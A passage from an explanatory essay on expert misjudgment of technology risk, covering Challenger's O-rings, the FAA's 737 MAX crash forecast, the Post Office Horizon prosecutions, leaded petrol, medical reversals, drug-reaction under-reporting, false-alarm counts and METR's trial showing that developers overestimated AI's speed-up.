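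In 1989 the statisticians Siddhartha Dalal, Edward Fowlkes and Bruce Hoadley used the same flights to estimate the risk that *Challenger* had faced. They modelled how the chance of ring damage changed with temperature, and how likely damage was to make both rings fail. They estimated that the probability of a catastrophic field-joint failure was at least 13 per cent at 31°F, and would have been about 2 per cent if NASA had waited for 60°F. No shuttle had flown with rings colder than 53°F, so the higher figure assumes that the trend continued for another 22 degrees.

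Thiokol's bench tests in 1985 gave a physical reason to expect that cold would impair the seal. Engineers squeezed a rubber ring between metal plates and then moved the plates apart, as the pressure in a booster would. In flight, the joint had to seal in a fraction of a second. At 100°F the rubber stayed in contact with the metal. At 75°F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 50°F it had not regained contact after ten minutes.

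A better chart might not have stopped the launch, because the people who made the final decision took no part in the argument. They didn't know that Thiokol had first advised against launching, or that its engineers still objected. The Presidential Commission thought it highly unlikely that they would have launched if they had known all the facts, though it made that judgment knowing how the flight ended.

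### The normalisation of deviance

The sociologist Diane Vaughan spent years studying records of the disaster for *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). She argued that NASA's managers had mostly followed the rules, whereas many people had concluded that they knowingly gambled with lives to keep to a schedule. Each time a booster came back with unexpected damage, engineers studied it and concluded that the risk was acceptable. That conclusion became the standard for judging the next case, so damage that would have alarmed everyone in 1980 was considered normal by 1985. Vaughan called this process the *normalisation of deviance*.

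The way NASA passed reports upward contributed to the misjudgment. After the flight at 53°F in January 1985, Thiokol prepared an 18-page analysis for Marshall, in which it concluded that cold made leaks more likely. The version that reached headquarters two weeks later was one page long, didn't mention temperature, and described the risk as acceptable.

In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the commission's report, the physicist Richard Feynman attacked each step of the officials' reasoning. Officials had claimed a "safety factor of three" because gas had burned only a third as deep into a ring as it would need to for the ring to fail. Feynman compared this to a new bridge whose beam cracks a third of the way through under its expected load. The bridge has no safety factor, because the beam was never meant to crack.

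Feynman found that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle ranged from about 1 in 100 among working engineers to 1 in 100,000 among managers. The managers' figure implied that NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one. An air force safety officer had counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900 flights of solid-fuel rockets. Each shuttle launch used two such rockets, and Feynman thought careful work might bring the failure rate of a mature one slightly below 1 in 100.

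The shuttle's record of 24 successful flights in a row could not support the managers' claims about its safety. At a failure rate of 1 per cent, the chance of such a record is 0.99²⁴, or 79 per cent, which is almost as high as it would be for a much safer machine. Even at a failure rate of 11 per cent, the chance would be about 6 per cent.

Charles Perrow, another sociologist who studied accidents, objected that Vaughan's explanation plays down power by stressing culture. Some of the engineers didn't regard the damage as normal. In July 1985 Roger Boisjoly of Thiokol warned his company's head of engineering that a field-joint failure could kill the crew, and in October a colleague opened a memorandum about the slow progress of repairs with the word "HELP!" Normalisation explains well how flight after flight passed its review between 1981 and 1985, but it is less convincing as an explanation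 of why managers overruled plainly alarmed engineers on the evening before Challenger's last launch.

The idea is also much easier to apply after a disaster. Every complicated machine departs from its design in some ways, and engineers who accept a departure are often right. Feynman's criticism contains a more useful test, which is whether anybody understands the cause of the departure. The erosion varied from flight to flight for reasons NASA could not explain, so the limits of past erosion gave little assurance about the next flight.

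### A forecast of 15 crashes

The 737 MAX entered service in May 2017 with flight-control software called MCAS, which pushed the aircraft's nose down when a single sensor showed it pointing too steeply into the airflow. On 29 October 2018, a faulty sensor triggered MCAS more than 20 times on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta, and the aircraft crashed into the sea, killing all 189 people on board.

Nine days later the US aviation regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), issued an emergency directive. It told pilots to treat such an event as a runaway stabiliser, a known fault in which the tail surface that tilts the aircraft moves by itself. The directive did not mention MCAS, and most 737 MAX pilots had never heard of it. The FAA later explained that an unfamiliar name might have confused crews in an emergency. Mica Endsley, a former chief scientist of the US Air Force, disagreed.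 She told Congress that the warning signs in the cockpit differed from those of an ordinary runaway stabiliser, and that this would slow a crew's diagnosis.

The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) describes a risk analysis that FAA staff completed on 3 December. They estimated that without a change to MCAS, the fleet could have more than 15 fatal crashes over its life, with over 2,900 deaths. The estimate assumed 4,800 aircraft and a fleet life of 30 years, and it accounted for the directive. The staff expected Boeing to have a permanent fix by July 2019.

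The forecast depended heavily on what pilots would do. The FAA assumed that 99 crews in 100 would respond correctly, and AIN's *FAA Projected MCAS Could Cause 15 More Max Crashes* (2019) adds that they would have to do so within ten seconds. In simplified form:

expected crashes = false activations of MCAS × share of crews that fail to recover

If 1 per cent of crews fail to recover from a false activation, 15 crashes imply about 1,500 false activations over the fleet's life. If 10 per cent fail, those 1,500 activations would cause 150 crashes.

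There was little evidence for the assumption that only 1 per cent of crews would fail. In 2012 a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator and called the outcome "catastrophic", but Boeing could find no record of having told the FAA. The FAA did have some evidence from service. In November 2018 Indonesian investigators had reported that the Lion Air aircraft that crashed had suffered the same fault on its previous flight, when a different crew landed it. So two crews were known to have faced the fault, and one had failed. If only 1 per cent of crews fail, the chance of at least one failure in two attempts is about 2 per cent. Two flights are a tiny sample, and neither crew had seen the directive, but nobody had a larger sample of real emergencies.

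### Why the 737 MAX kept flying

Most of the 15 forecast crashes lay far in the future, so the forecast was a weaker reason to ground the aircraft than it sounds. Spread evenly over 4,800 aircraft and 30 years, 15 crashes amount to one for every 9,600 aircraft-years of service. The 737 MAX fleet in March 2019 had 387 aircraft, which would complete about 260 aircraft-years in eight months. On these figures, the chance of another crash before the fix was a little under 3 per cent. It would have been perhaps twice that if the fleet grew slowly, because the 15 crashes would be spread over fewer aircraft-years.

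Good Morning America reported that the FAA had done the analysis to decide how soon Boeing must deliver the fix. A risk of a few per cent may have seemed tolerable for that purpose, although it was a high chance of losing an airliner full of people. The estimate also depended on the assumption about pilots. If 10 per cent of crews failed, the chance of a crash within the eight months would have been about 24 per cent.

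Officials had other reasons to wait. In late November a Boeing representative told American Airlines pilots that the new software might take about six weeks. Ali Bahrami, the FAA's head of aviation safety, later told the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure that the aircraft's design relied on pilots to step in. Boeing and the FAA also reviewed the approval of MCAS and found gaps in the testing but no breach of the regulations, and they treated compliance as a proxy for safety. Boeing delivered nearly 150 more aircraft in the five months after the first crash.

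On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed six minutes after take-off, killing 157 people. By 12 March authorities in China, Britain, Australia and several other countries had grounded the aircraft, but the FAA said it had no data to justify doing the same. The next morning Boeing showed Ali Bahrami, the FAA's head of aviation safety, that the aircraft had moved in similar ways to the Lion Air 737 MAX that crashed in October 2018. Investigators had also found a part in the wreckage showing that the wing flaps were up, as they must be for MCAS, the aircraft's automatic nose-down system, to operate. The FAA grounded the fleet that afternoon. Foreign regulators had acted because they could no longer be sure the aircraft was safe, without waiting for the evidence of danger that the FAA required.

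Stephen Dickson, who took over the FAA after the second crash, told Congress in December 2019 that the agency had not known the root cause of the first crash when it made its forecast. In later written answers, he said it had known that a faulty sensor had set off MCAS. Good Morning America reported that he agreed the forecast showed an unacceptable risk but pointed to the directive the FAA had already issued. Boeing said it had learned "many hard lessons", and Republicans on the committee called the report partisan, according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*.

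Democratic staff wrote the report, and its finding of regulatory capture is disputable. The forecast is harder to dismiss because the FAA's own staff wrote it three months before the second crash. The committee could not establish how many senior officials had seen the forecast. The FAA would not hand over its internal messages about it, and Bahrami said he had not known the details.

Later reviews focused on the method. The National Academies' *Evaluation of the Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology* (2022) identified gaps in the FAA's guidance on using the method's forecasts, and their uncertainty, to make decisions. The Columbian, reporting on that review, noted that the method produces very precise probabilities from subjective judgments. The transport department's inspector general recommended that the FAA document how it decides whether to ground a fleet, and HSToday reports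 that the FAA agreed.

### The Post Office and Horizon

From 1999 the Post Office, which the British government owns, installed an accounting system called Horizon in its branches. Fujitsu supplied and ran it. Self-employed subpostmasters managed most branches, under contracts that made them liable for losses caused by their own carelessness or error. In practice, if Horizon recorded more cash than was in the till, the Post Office expected the subpostmaster to pay the difference.

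Subpostmasters could see the figures Horizon reported but not how it had calculated them. For much of this time, they also had to accept those figures before their branch could start a new accounting period. Some signed accounts they believed were wrong so they could open the next morning, and the Post Office then charged them with false accounting. Between 1999 and 2015, prosecutors brought cases against more than 900 people based on Horizon's figures. The Post Office brought most of these cases itself, as private prosecutions. It was therefore the alleged victim, the investigator and the prosecutor, and it also depended on the system that supplied the evidence.

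The Post Office blamed subpostmasters much as the US Navy had blamed submarine crews for faulty torpedoes. Submarine captains could discuss the failures with each other, but the Post Office's helpline staff told many subpostmasters that nobody else was having such trouble. Investigators treated each shortfall as a question about one person's honesty, and subpostmasters could not read Fujitsu's logs of known errors. Lee Castleton, who ran a branch in Yorkshire, called for help 91 times. In 2007 the High Court held that he was bound by the accounts he had signed unless he could prove them wrong. He lost the case, which was over about £25,000, and had to pay about £321,000 in costs.

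English law made such proof harder to obtain. Until 2000, a prosecutor who relied on computer records had to show that the computer had been working properly. Parliament abolished that rule on the advice of the Law Commission, which thought it burdensome and believed that most computer errors were either obvious or came from the data people typed in. Courts then presumed that a computer was working unless there was evidence that it was not. Subpostmasters therefore needed evidence of a fault, which the Post Office and Fujitsu held.

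Horizon's overall accuracy was weak evidence that any particular shortfall was real, although the Post Office often replied to critics, correctly, that the system handled enormous numbers of transactions without error. Suppose 14,000 branches each complete 12 sets of accounts a year, and the software creates a false shortfall in one set in 1,000. Horizon then gets 99.9 per cent of the accounts right but still produces 168 false shortfalls a year. If theft causes another 100 shortfalls a year, 63 per cent of all shortfalls are false. These figures are invented, but they show why a prosecutor needed to compare how often the software failed with how often subpostmasters stole, rather than rely on the accuracy of the whole system.

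Some people at the Post Office knew about particular faults in Horizon. In 2010 a bug affected 62 branches, and notes of a meeting between Post Office and Fujitsu staff record a concern that if the bug became widely known, branches might lose confidence in Horizon and cite the bug to dispute other shortfalls. The same year a senior manager, Rod Ismay, wrote an internal defence of the system in which he advised against an independent review, partly because the Post Office would have to disclose it in court, where any sign of doubt could halt the prosecutions.

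Outside accountants hired by the Post Office reported in 2013 on two bugs in Horizon that had affected 76 branches. A lawyer then advised the Post Office that a Fujitsu engineer, who had given expert evidence for the prosecution, had failed to disclose faults he knew about. The wider problems became public because 555 claimants, led by former subpostmaster Alan Bates, sued the Post Office. In December 2019 Mr Justice Fraser ruled that the original version of Horizon had not been remotely robust, and that bugs could and did cause false shortfalls. He also found that Fujitsu staff could change branch accounts remotely, which the Post Office had long denied. The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in April 2021, and Parliament overturned hundreds more by legislation in 2024.

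A public inquiry under Sir Wyn Williams, a retired judge, gained the power to compel evidence in 2021. The first volume of his final report, published in July 2025, dealt mainly with the harm and compensation. Williams found that some Post Office and Fujitsu employees knew, or at least should have known, that the original system could produce false figures, while the Post Office kept treating the system's data as accurate. He also reported that at least 13 people may have killed themselves as a result. He left the full account of who was responsible for later volumes.

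Incentives explain only part of what happened with Horizon. Many investigators and helpline staff probably believed what they said, since each saw a series of separate cases in which a person's account conflicted with the computer's records. The Post Office could have counted the disputes across all its branches, or compared shortfalls before and after it installed the system. Either would have taken little effort. A sudden rise in apparent theft among people the Post Office had trusted for years should at least have prompted a check of the software, even though it could also have meant that Horizon was detecting more theft.

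### Warnings that came to nothing

Governments order inquiries after something has gone badly wrong, and investigators then look for earlier warnings, which they usually find. Suppose a regulator receives 1,000 warnings about aircraft, ten of which will end in a crash if nobody acts. A strict policy that grounds aircraft after 300 of the warnings prevents nine crashes, while a lenient one that grounds them after 50 prevents six.

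| | Strict policy | Lenient policy |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes, each after a warning the regulator set aside | 1 | 4 |
| Warnings set aside that came to nothing | 699 | 946 |
| Groundings that prevented no crash | 291 | 44 |

Every crash inquiry will find a neglected warning. Investigators won't see the hundreds of similar warnings that officials neglected without harm, or the groundings that prevented no crash. An inquiry can therefore show that an organisation had the evidence to correct its mistaken belief, but not whether it ignored warnings more often than a well-run organisation would.

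Feynman partly got round this by looking equally closely at parts that had not failed, *Challenger*'s three liquid-fuel main engines, which worked perfectly on its last flight. He found the same slackness there. Under the original rule, two sample engines had to run without failure for twice as long as NASA meant to use the engine. After cracks appeared in turbine blades, NASA instead limited the blades to 1,375 seconds at full power, the running time at which inspectors had first found a crack. The previous inspection had been at 1,100 seconds, so the crack could have started well before the limit, and later tests found cracks at 1,150 seconds.

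Standards had therefore slipped on more than the part that failed, and this didn't always lead to disaster. Feynman also found that engineers had worked hard on the engines' faults. There were about 16 serious failures in 250,000 seconds of running, 13 of them in the first half. An inquiry that looked only at the boosters would have missed both the wider problem and the evidence of improvement.

The shuttle *Columbia* was lost in 2003 after a piece of insulating foam broke off the fuel tank during launch and made a hole in the wing. The investigating board found that foam had come off on more than 80 per cent of the 79 missions with usable pictures. NASA had again come to treat unexpected damage as routine, which supports Vaughan's argument. Each loss of foam would also have looked like a weak warning at the time, since more than 60 missions had lost foam and only one had ended in disaster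 because of it.

Acting on every warning would be impractical, so organisations need to decide how much risk justifies a response. *On Signals, Response, and Risk Mitigation* presents a framework for setting such thresholds, with examples of successful as well as failed monitoring. In the simplest version, a regulator should ground an aircraft if:

chance of a crash before the fix × harm from a crash > harm from grounding

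If a crash is 20 times as bad as a grounding, the regulator should ground the aircraft when the chance of a crash exceeds 5 per cent. For the 737 MAX, that chance would be a little under 3 per cent if 1 per cent of crews failed to recover, and 24 per cent if 10 per cent failed. The decision therefore depended almost entirely on the share of crews who would fail to recover, which nobody had tested.

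The FAA often forecasts the accident risk from a defect, and in many cases it presumably lets aircraft fly while the manufacturer prepares a repair. It could compare all those forecasts with the accidents that followed to learn whether its misjudgment of the 737 MAX was a rare mistake or an example of a general tendency to expect too much of pilots.

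## Re-tests of products and practices in wide use

Case studies can't show how often experts misjudge technologies, but some researchers have counted errors across many medical treatments, drug reactions and health scares. Others have measured the effect of a single product, such as lead in petrol, on a whole population.

### Leaded petrol and the burden of proof

Tetraethyl lead stops petrol engines from knocking. Petrol containing it went on sale in the United States in 1923, and some of the workers who made the additive died of lead poisoning. In May 1925 the Surgeon General, who headed the US Public Health Service, called a conference to consider whether leaded petrol also endangered the public. *Clair Patterson and Robert Kehoe's Paradigm of "Show Me the Data"* (Nriagu, 1998) describes how Kehoe, a doctor who advised the manufacturer, Ethyl, set the terms of the debate for the next four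 decades.

Kehoe told the conference that Ethyl would stop selling its lead additive as soon as anyone showed that it was a real hazard, but that nobody should discard such a useful product on the basis of opinion. Another doctor proposed the opposite rule, withholding leaded petrol until somebody showed that it was not poisonous. Hardly anyone had studied the general public, so the decision depended more on the choice of rule than on the evidence. Most of the data at the conference came from the industry or from industry-sponsored government studies.

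A committee of seven experts reported in January 1926 that there were no good grounds for banning leaded petrol, but it warned that longer use might cause chronic disease and wanted the investigation to continue. The Public Health Service took Kehoe's advice and left further studies to the lead industry, which built his laboratory, paid nearly all of his salary and financed most of his research. By the early 1970s, more than 270,000 tons of lead a year were going into American petrol.

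Kehoe was not unreasonable to ask for evidence before a useful product was banned, though Nriagu criticizes him severely. The problem was that the companies with the most to lose from a finding of harm paid for nearly all the research that might have found it. The committee had recommended a way to get better feedback, but the government chose not to fund it.

### Typical lead and natural lead

Kehoe regarded lead as a natural part of the environment and some absorption of it as normal. In experiments on volunteers, he found that people usually reached a balance in which they excreted as much lead as they took in. This sounds reassuring, but a balance can occur at almost any level of exposure. In the simplest model, the body excretes a fixed fraction *k* of its stored lead each day, and the store stops growing when:

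stored lead = daily intake ÷ *k*

A person who takes in 100 times the natural amount will also reach a balance, with 100 times as much lead in the body.

Kehoe also estimated safe limits. He put the limit for air at about 100 micrograms per cubic metre, and he reported no lead poisoning in young children with less than 80 micrograms per 100 grams of blood. Both figures depended on defining poisoning as an illness that a doctor could diagnose. This proxy for harm would miss any damage too slight or too gradual to send a patient to a doctor.

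In 1965 the geochemist Clair Patterson estimated that the typical American's body contained about 100 times the natural level of lead. According to Caltech, where he worked, most experts then believed that natural and industrial sources contributed about equally to the lead people took in. Patterson estimated that the air contained about 0.0005 micrograms of lead per cubic metre before industry and more than 1 microgram in the cities of his day, roughly 2,000 times as much.

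Researchers could not have learned the natural level of lead in the human body by comparing Americans with one another, because everyone had absorbed industrial lead. Patterson used geology to estimate that level. His argument concerned exposure, however, and he could only infer that lead was doing harm below the level at which doctors diagnosed poisoning.

### The blood survey of 1976–80

In the 1970s American refiners began to use less lead in petrol, partly because it ruined the catalytic converters on new cars. A national health survey happened to be under way at the time, and LEAD Action News reports that the government analysed blood from 9,933 participants. The CDC, the US public health agency, found that average blood lead fell from 15.8 micrograms per decilitre in February 1976 to 10.0 in February 1980, a drop of 36.7 per cent. It fell in men and women, in every racial group and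 at every age. Season, income, region and laboratory error did not explain the change.

Over the same four years, the amount of lead in American petrol fell by half, according to the Cry Wolf Project (1983). A rough calculation shows how much this could mean. If lead from other sources stayed constant, and the part from petrol fell in proportion to the lead in petrol, then:

share of blood lead from petrol in 1976 ≈ 36.7 ÷ 50 ≈ 73 per cent

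An experiment in Turin gave a much lower figure. Petrol there contained lead from Broken Hill in Australia, which has a distinctive mix of isotopes (heavier and lighter forms of the element). After 1979 the Broken Hill signature in people's blood weakened by about 30 per cent, which suggested that petrol supplied roughly that share of their lead. Lead from older petrol would have remained in soil and in people's bones, so the Turin figure may be too low. The American figure may be too high if other sources of lead declined there too. Petrol may also have supplied a larger share in the United States, but its contribution was large by either estimate.

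The survey let the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) estimate more directly how far blood lead would fall for each reduction in petrol lead, whichever route the lead took into the body. Tracing lead from exhaust fumes to the air people breathe can miss the lead they swallow in dust and food. The agency used the estimated relationship between petrol lead and blood lead in the cost-benefit analysis for its 1985 rule, which cut the lead allowed in leaded petrol by about 90 per cent, from 1.1 to 0.1 grams a gallon.

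Later surveys did much to settle the argument about natural lead. Quest Diagnostics' *Childhood blood lead levels have declined by 95%* reports that the average for children aged one to five fell from 15.2 micrograms per decilitre in 1976–80 to 0.83 in 2011–16. Natural sources can therefore have supplied at most about 5 per cent of the earlier level, whereas experts had once assumed they supplied half.

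Blood surveys measure how much lead people have absorbed, but other studies were needed to find out how it affected them. In 1979 Herbert Needleman linked higher levels of lead in children's teeth to lower scores on intelligence tests. In *Clair Patterson and Robert Kehoe* (1998), he asked why it had taken two years to put lead into petrol and 60 to take it out.

### Treatments that failed a re-test

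A medical reversal occurs when a new study finds that an established treatment is no better than doing less, or than an older treatment it replaced. For *A decade of reversal* (2013), Prasad, Vandross and colleagues read every original article that the *New England Journal of Medicine* published from 2001 to 2010. Of the 1,344 articles about a medical practice, 363 tested one that doctors already used. The new evidence contradicted 146 of these practices (40 per cent) and upheld 138 (38 per cent). The other 79 tests were inconclusive.

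*A comprehensive review of randomized clinical trials in three medical journals* (Herrera-Perez, Haslam and colleagues, 2019) then covered the same journal from 2011 to 2017, and *JAMA* and the *Lancet* from 2003 to 2017. It included only randomised trials, which assign patients to treatments by chance. At least two reviewers classified each trial, and physicians checked every apparent reversal. The team also looked for systematic reviews, which combine the results of many studies, and dropped 19 reversals that they refuted. A later count, *The frequency of medical reversals in a cross-sectional analysis*, used a similar method for cancer journals.

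| Review | Journals | Tests of established practices | Reversals | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prasad and colleagues | One general journal, 2001–10 | 363 | 146 | 40% |
| Herrera-Perez and colleagues | Three general journals, 2003–17 | 1,644 | 396 | 24% |
| *The frequency of medical reversals in a cross-sectional analysis* | Cancer journals, 2009–18 | 495 | 64 | 13% |

Herrera-Perez and colleagues give their result as 13 per cent because they divide by all 3,017 trials, including those of new treatments. Dividing only by the trials of established practices gives 24 per cent, the figure to compare with Prasad's 40 per cent.

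Many of the contradicted treatments had a plausible reason to work. Paramedics tire while giving chest compressions, which become slower and shallower, so a machine that keeps a steady rhythm ought to save more lives. American regulators allowed one such machine onto the market in 2002. In a trial published in 2006, 5.8 per cent of patients treated with the machine survived to leave hospital, compared with 9.9 per cent of those treated by hand. That difference could have been chance, but patients treated with the machine were also clearly less likely to survive with good brain function (3.1 against 7.5 per cent). Steady compressions were a misleading proxy for survival in this trial.

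Some of the other reversals are less certain. Herrera-Perez and colleagues usually counted a trial as negative if it found no statistically significant benefit, which is weaker than showing that there was none. One reversal they list is a trial of annual breast screening for women in their forties, with 160,921 participants. Deaths from breast cancer were 17 per cent lower in the screened group, but the margin of error ran from a 34 per cent reduction to a 4 per cent increase. That result neither establishes a benefit nor rules out a substantial one. Systematic reviews confirmed just over half of the 396 reversals. For the rest, the reviews were inconclusive or did not exist.

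### Why 40 per cent is not medicine's error rate

When *A decade of reversal* came out, Advisory Board's *Mayo Clinic study* (2013) reported that about 40 per cent of current medical practices might be ineffective. But *A decade of reversal* found this only among practices that researchers had chosen to re-test and whose results one journal had chosen to publish. Researchers have little reason to run an expensive trial of a treatment nobody doubts, and doing so would often be unethical. For example, no ethics committee would let them withhold insulin from patients with type 1 diabetes to see whether it works. Editors may also prefer surprising results.

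Suppose doctors use 1,000 treatments, of which 100 don't work. Researchers are good at picking out doubtful ones, so they test 40 of the 100 that don't work and only 60 of the 900 that do. Forty per cent of the tested treatments will prove ineffective, although only 10 per cent of all the treatments in use are.

In this example a useless treatment is six times as likely to face a test as a useful one. If that ratio is *r*, a 40 per cent failure rate among tested treatments implies:

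true share of ineffective treatments = 0.4 ÷ (0.4 + 0.6*r*)

If researchers had picked treatments at random, *r* would be 1 and the true share would be 40 per cent. But *r* could also be below 1, because doctors may avoid testing the treatments they are most attached to, and companies the products that already sell well. If useless treatments were half as likely to be tested as useful ones, the true share would be 57 per cent. Nobody knows *r*, so we can't tell from the reviews whether the overall rate is above or below 40 per cent.

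There is some evidence from funding that companies avoid such tests. In the 2019 review, companies were the sole funders of 9 per cent of the trials that produced reversals, and 64 per cent of those trials had no industry money. By comparison, industry funded between 35 and 49 per cent of the trials in the main American register from 2006 to 2014. Part of the gap probably arises because companies mostly test new products, and trials of new products cannot produce a reversal.

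The reviews also count trials rather than distinct practices. Two of the 20 examples that Herrera-Perez and colleagues describe in detail are trials of the same operation, coronary bypass on a beating heart. And the reviews give a rare treatment the same weight as one that millions of people receive, so even a true error rate for treatments would not show how many patients get care that doesn't help them.

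### Drug reactions that nobody reports

Trials of a new drug usually include too few patients to reveal rare side effects. Regulators therefore ask doctors, and in many countries patients, to report suspected reactions after the drug goes on sale. This kind of post-market monitoring depends on busy people noticing a problem, suspecting the drug and filling in a form.

Hazell and Shakir (2006), in *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions*, reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries in which researchers had searched intensively for reactions and then checked how many had been officially reported. In the median study, 94 per cent had not. For serious reactions, the median unreported share was 80 per cent in general practice and 95 per cent in hospitals. García-Abeijon, Costa and colleagues (2023), in *Factors Associated with Underreporting of Adverse Drug Reactions by Health Care Professionals*,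 note that an earlier review found that health workers' knowledge and attitudes were strongly linked to failure to report.

If 94 per cent of reactions go unreported, there are about 17 reactions for every report (1 ÷ 0.06). But the middle half of the studies ranged from 82 to 98 per cent, which implies between about 6 and 50 reactions per report. A regulator with 100 reports could infer anything from about 560 reactions to 5,000.

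Using the same multiplier for every drug can also rank the drugs in the wrong order, because doctors may be much more likely to report reactions to a drug that has been in the news, as in this invented example.

| | Older drug | Drug in the news |
|---|---|---|
| Actual reactions | 2,000 | 500 |
| Share reported | 2% | 20% |
| Reports received | 40 | 100 |
| Estimate with a multiplier of 17 | 680 | 1,700 |

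The older drug causes four times as many reactions as the newer one, but the reports make it seem to cause fewer than half as many. If reports about one drug suddenly double, the cause may be more harm, more patients or a television programme that prompted people to report. Registers of AI incidents that rely on voluntary reports have the same weakness. A report also records only a suspicion that the drug caused the illness, since some of the patients would have fallen ill without it.

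Hazell and Shakir's median is uncertain today because the studies behind it date from before 2006, when online reporting was still new. Better reporting would raise the number of reports even if the drugs caused no more harm than before.

Reports of harm are useful for discovering that a problem may exist. In 1976 the US government began a campaign to vaccinate the whole population against swine flu. By mid-December it had received reports of 107 cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disease, including six deaths. The disease appeared in one in every 100,000 to 200,000 vaccinated people, and in fewer than one in a million unvaccinated people. Doctors may have been more likely to report cases in vaccinated patients, but such a large gap was good reason to stop. The campaign also proved unnecessary, because the epidemic never came. Hansen and Tickner, in *The precautionary principle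 and false alarms*, count the swine flu response as one of only four genuine false alarms they found when they searched for cases where regulators were too cautious.

### Eighty-eight alleged false alarms

In 2001, the European Environment Agency published a book of case studies in which governments had ignored early warnings about hazards. Its editors had asked industry for examples of precautions that turned out to be unnecessary, but received no suitable ones. For the second volume, Hansen and Tickner searched the literature, interviewed experts, and compiled 88 cases that somebody had called false alarms. Most came from a few books by critics of regulation.

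They counted a case as a false alarm only if a regulator had acted against a suspected risk and later evidence gave at least "high confidence" (a probability of 67 per cent or more) that the risk did not exist. Their full list breaks down as follows.

| Classification | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence still uncertain or disputed | 32 | Mobile phones and cancer |
| Real risk | 28 | Acid rain |
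| Alarm without any regulation | 11 | MMR vaccine and autism |
| Critics had considered only part of the risk | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Reducing one risk would increase another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| False alarm | 4 | Saccharin |

Besides swine flu, the false alarms were a warning label on the sweetener saccharin, limits on irradiating food to kill bacteria, and a US government decision to have farmers plant extra maize in case a crop disease returned.

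Hansen and Tickner conclude that fear of false alarms is misplaced because false alarms are rare compared with ignored warnings. Their count is too weak to support this. They accepted four of 88 accusations of false alarm, but that is not the share of regulations that were unnecessary. They also did not search for ignored warnings in the same way, so they have no comparable number for those. If every undecided case proved harmless, and regulators had acted in each, the number of false alarms would rise from four to 36.

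In *Regulatory False Positives*, the risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox (2007) criticised an earlier version of the study, which had reached the same count. He argued that it labelled many uncertain risks as real, for example by treating regulators' deliberately cautious assumptions as measurements and statistical associations as proof of cause and effect. Such criteria could hide false alarms even if there were many. Hansen and Tickner accept that other researchers might classify some cases differently, and they published their categories so that others could repeat the exercise, but they remain confident that genuine false alarms are few.

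False alarms are also hard to prove because showing that something is safe takes a lot of evidence. At that time, the World Health Organization's cancer agency had classified only one substance as probably not carcinogenic. A ban makes such evidence harder to get, which is the "hot stove" effect at a national scale.

Two of the four accepted cases, swine flu and the crop disease, were wrong forecasts about nature rather than misjudgments of a technology in use. Saccharin is also a doubtful example, because it caused bladder cancer in rats, and when the United States required the warning label in 1977, nobody could have known that the mechanism did not apply to people.

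Food irradiation is the best example of excessive caution about a technology already in use. American regulators approved irradiated bacon in 1963 and withdrew the approval in 1968, after some animals that ate irradiated food had fewer surviving young. The withdrawal was sensible at the time. Testing was difficult, partly because animals refused to eat food irradiated at very high doses. In 1981 the World Health Organization reviewed the research and found that food irradiated at moderate doses was safe to eat. US regulators then reviewed more than 400 animal studies and judged that only five were good enough to support safety on their own. They allowed irradiated spices in 1983 and other foods later, though many consumers still avoided irradiated food.

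### Base rates

None of these studies gives a base rate for how often experts misjudge the technologies they use. Greiner (2023), in *Regulatorisch Falsch Positive*, a German talk on risk assessment, compares regulatory decisions with diagnostic tests. Judging a test requires four numbers. For regulators, these would be the numbers of harmful and harmless products they restricted, and of harmful and harmless products they allowed. Hansen and Tickner looked for only one of the four, among cases that critics had already picked out.

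The medical reviews come closer because they start from everything a journal published, whatever the result. They support a narrow base rate. When researchers re-tested an established treatment and a major journal published the result, the evidence contradicted the treatment 13 to 40 per cent of the time, depending on the journals and the field. A hospital that plans to test ten treatments its doctors already doubt could start from that range and expect about one to four to fail. The range doesn't cover treatments nobody doubts. To estimate a rate for those, researchers would have to draw treatments at random from everything in use and re-test as many as they ethically could.

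## Experiments, trials and surveys of people who use AI

Re-tests of medical treatments show whether a treatment works, but they seldom record how much doctors thought it helped. In some studies of AI tools, researchers asked users or experts how much a tool helped and then measured its effect, which shows how far off those people's estimates were for those tasks. Most of the tools date from 2024 and 2025, and better ones have since replaced them, so the studies are more useful as evidence about human judgment than about what AI can do now.

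### A coin toss for every task

In the first half of 2025 METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, ran a randomised trial with 16 experienced programmers (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*). Each helped to maintain a large open-source project, whose code anybody can read and offer to improve, and had worked on it for five years on average. The developers listed real jobs the project needed, such as fixing a bug, and forecast how long each would take with AI and without it. A simulated coin toss then decided, for each job, whether the developer could use AI. If AI was allowed, developers could choose any tool or none. Most used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI assistant, running Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

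Defining the tasks first avoided a problem in earlier field studies, which had counted lines of code or the number of contributions. Both can rise when people use AI without any more work getting done, because the code is wordier or the developer splits a job into smaller pieces. METR compared the time taken:

change in time = (average time with AI allowed ÷ average time with AI forbidden) − 1

| | Change in time with AI |
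|---|---|
| Forecast by 34 economists | −39% |
| Forecast by 54 machine-learning experts | −38% |
| Forecast by the developers | −24% |
| Developers' estimate afterwards | −20% |
| Measured over 246 tasks | +19% |

The margin of error runs from 2 to 39 per cent longer, so the true slowdown may have been slight, but a 20 per cent time saving is far outside that range. The economists and machine-learning experts knew the trial's design, the projects involved and how many of the developers had used AI tools before. METR also offered them up to $50, and in some cases $100, for an accurate forecast.

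The developers could still tell long tasks from short ones. The correlation between expected and actual task times was about 0.6, with or without AI. Their skill at this judgment, combined with their error about what AI contributed, is an example of what Kahneman and Klein call fractionated expertise.

The developers could report how long a task took, and METR's measured times came from their own records, but they misjudged how long the task would have taken without AI. Suppose a task takes 100 minutes without AI and 119 minutes with it. A developer who believes that AI saved 20 per cent must think the task would have taken 149 minutes without it (119 ÷ 0.8). Nothing in the developer's experience contradicts that figure, because nobody does the same task twice.

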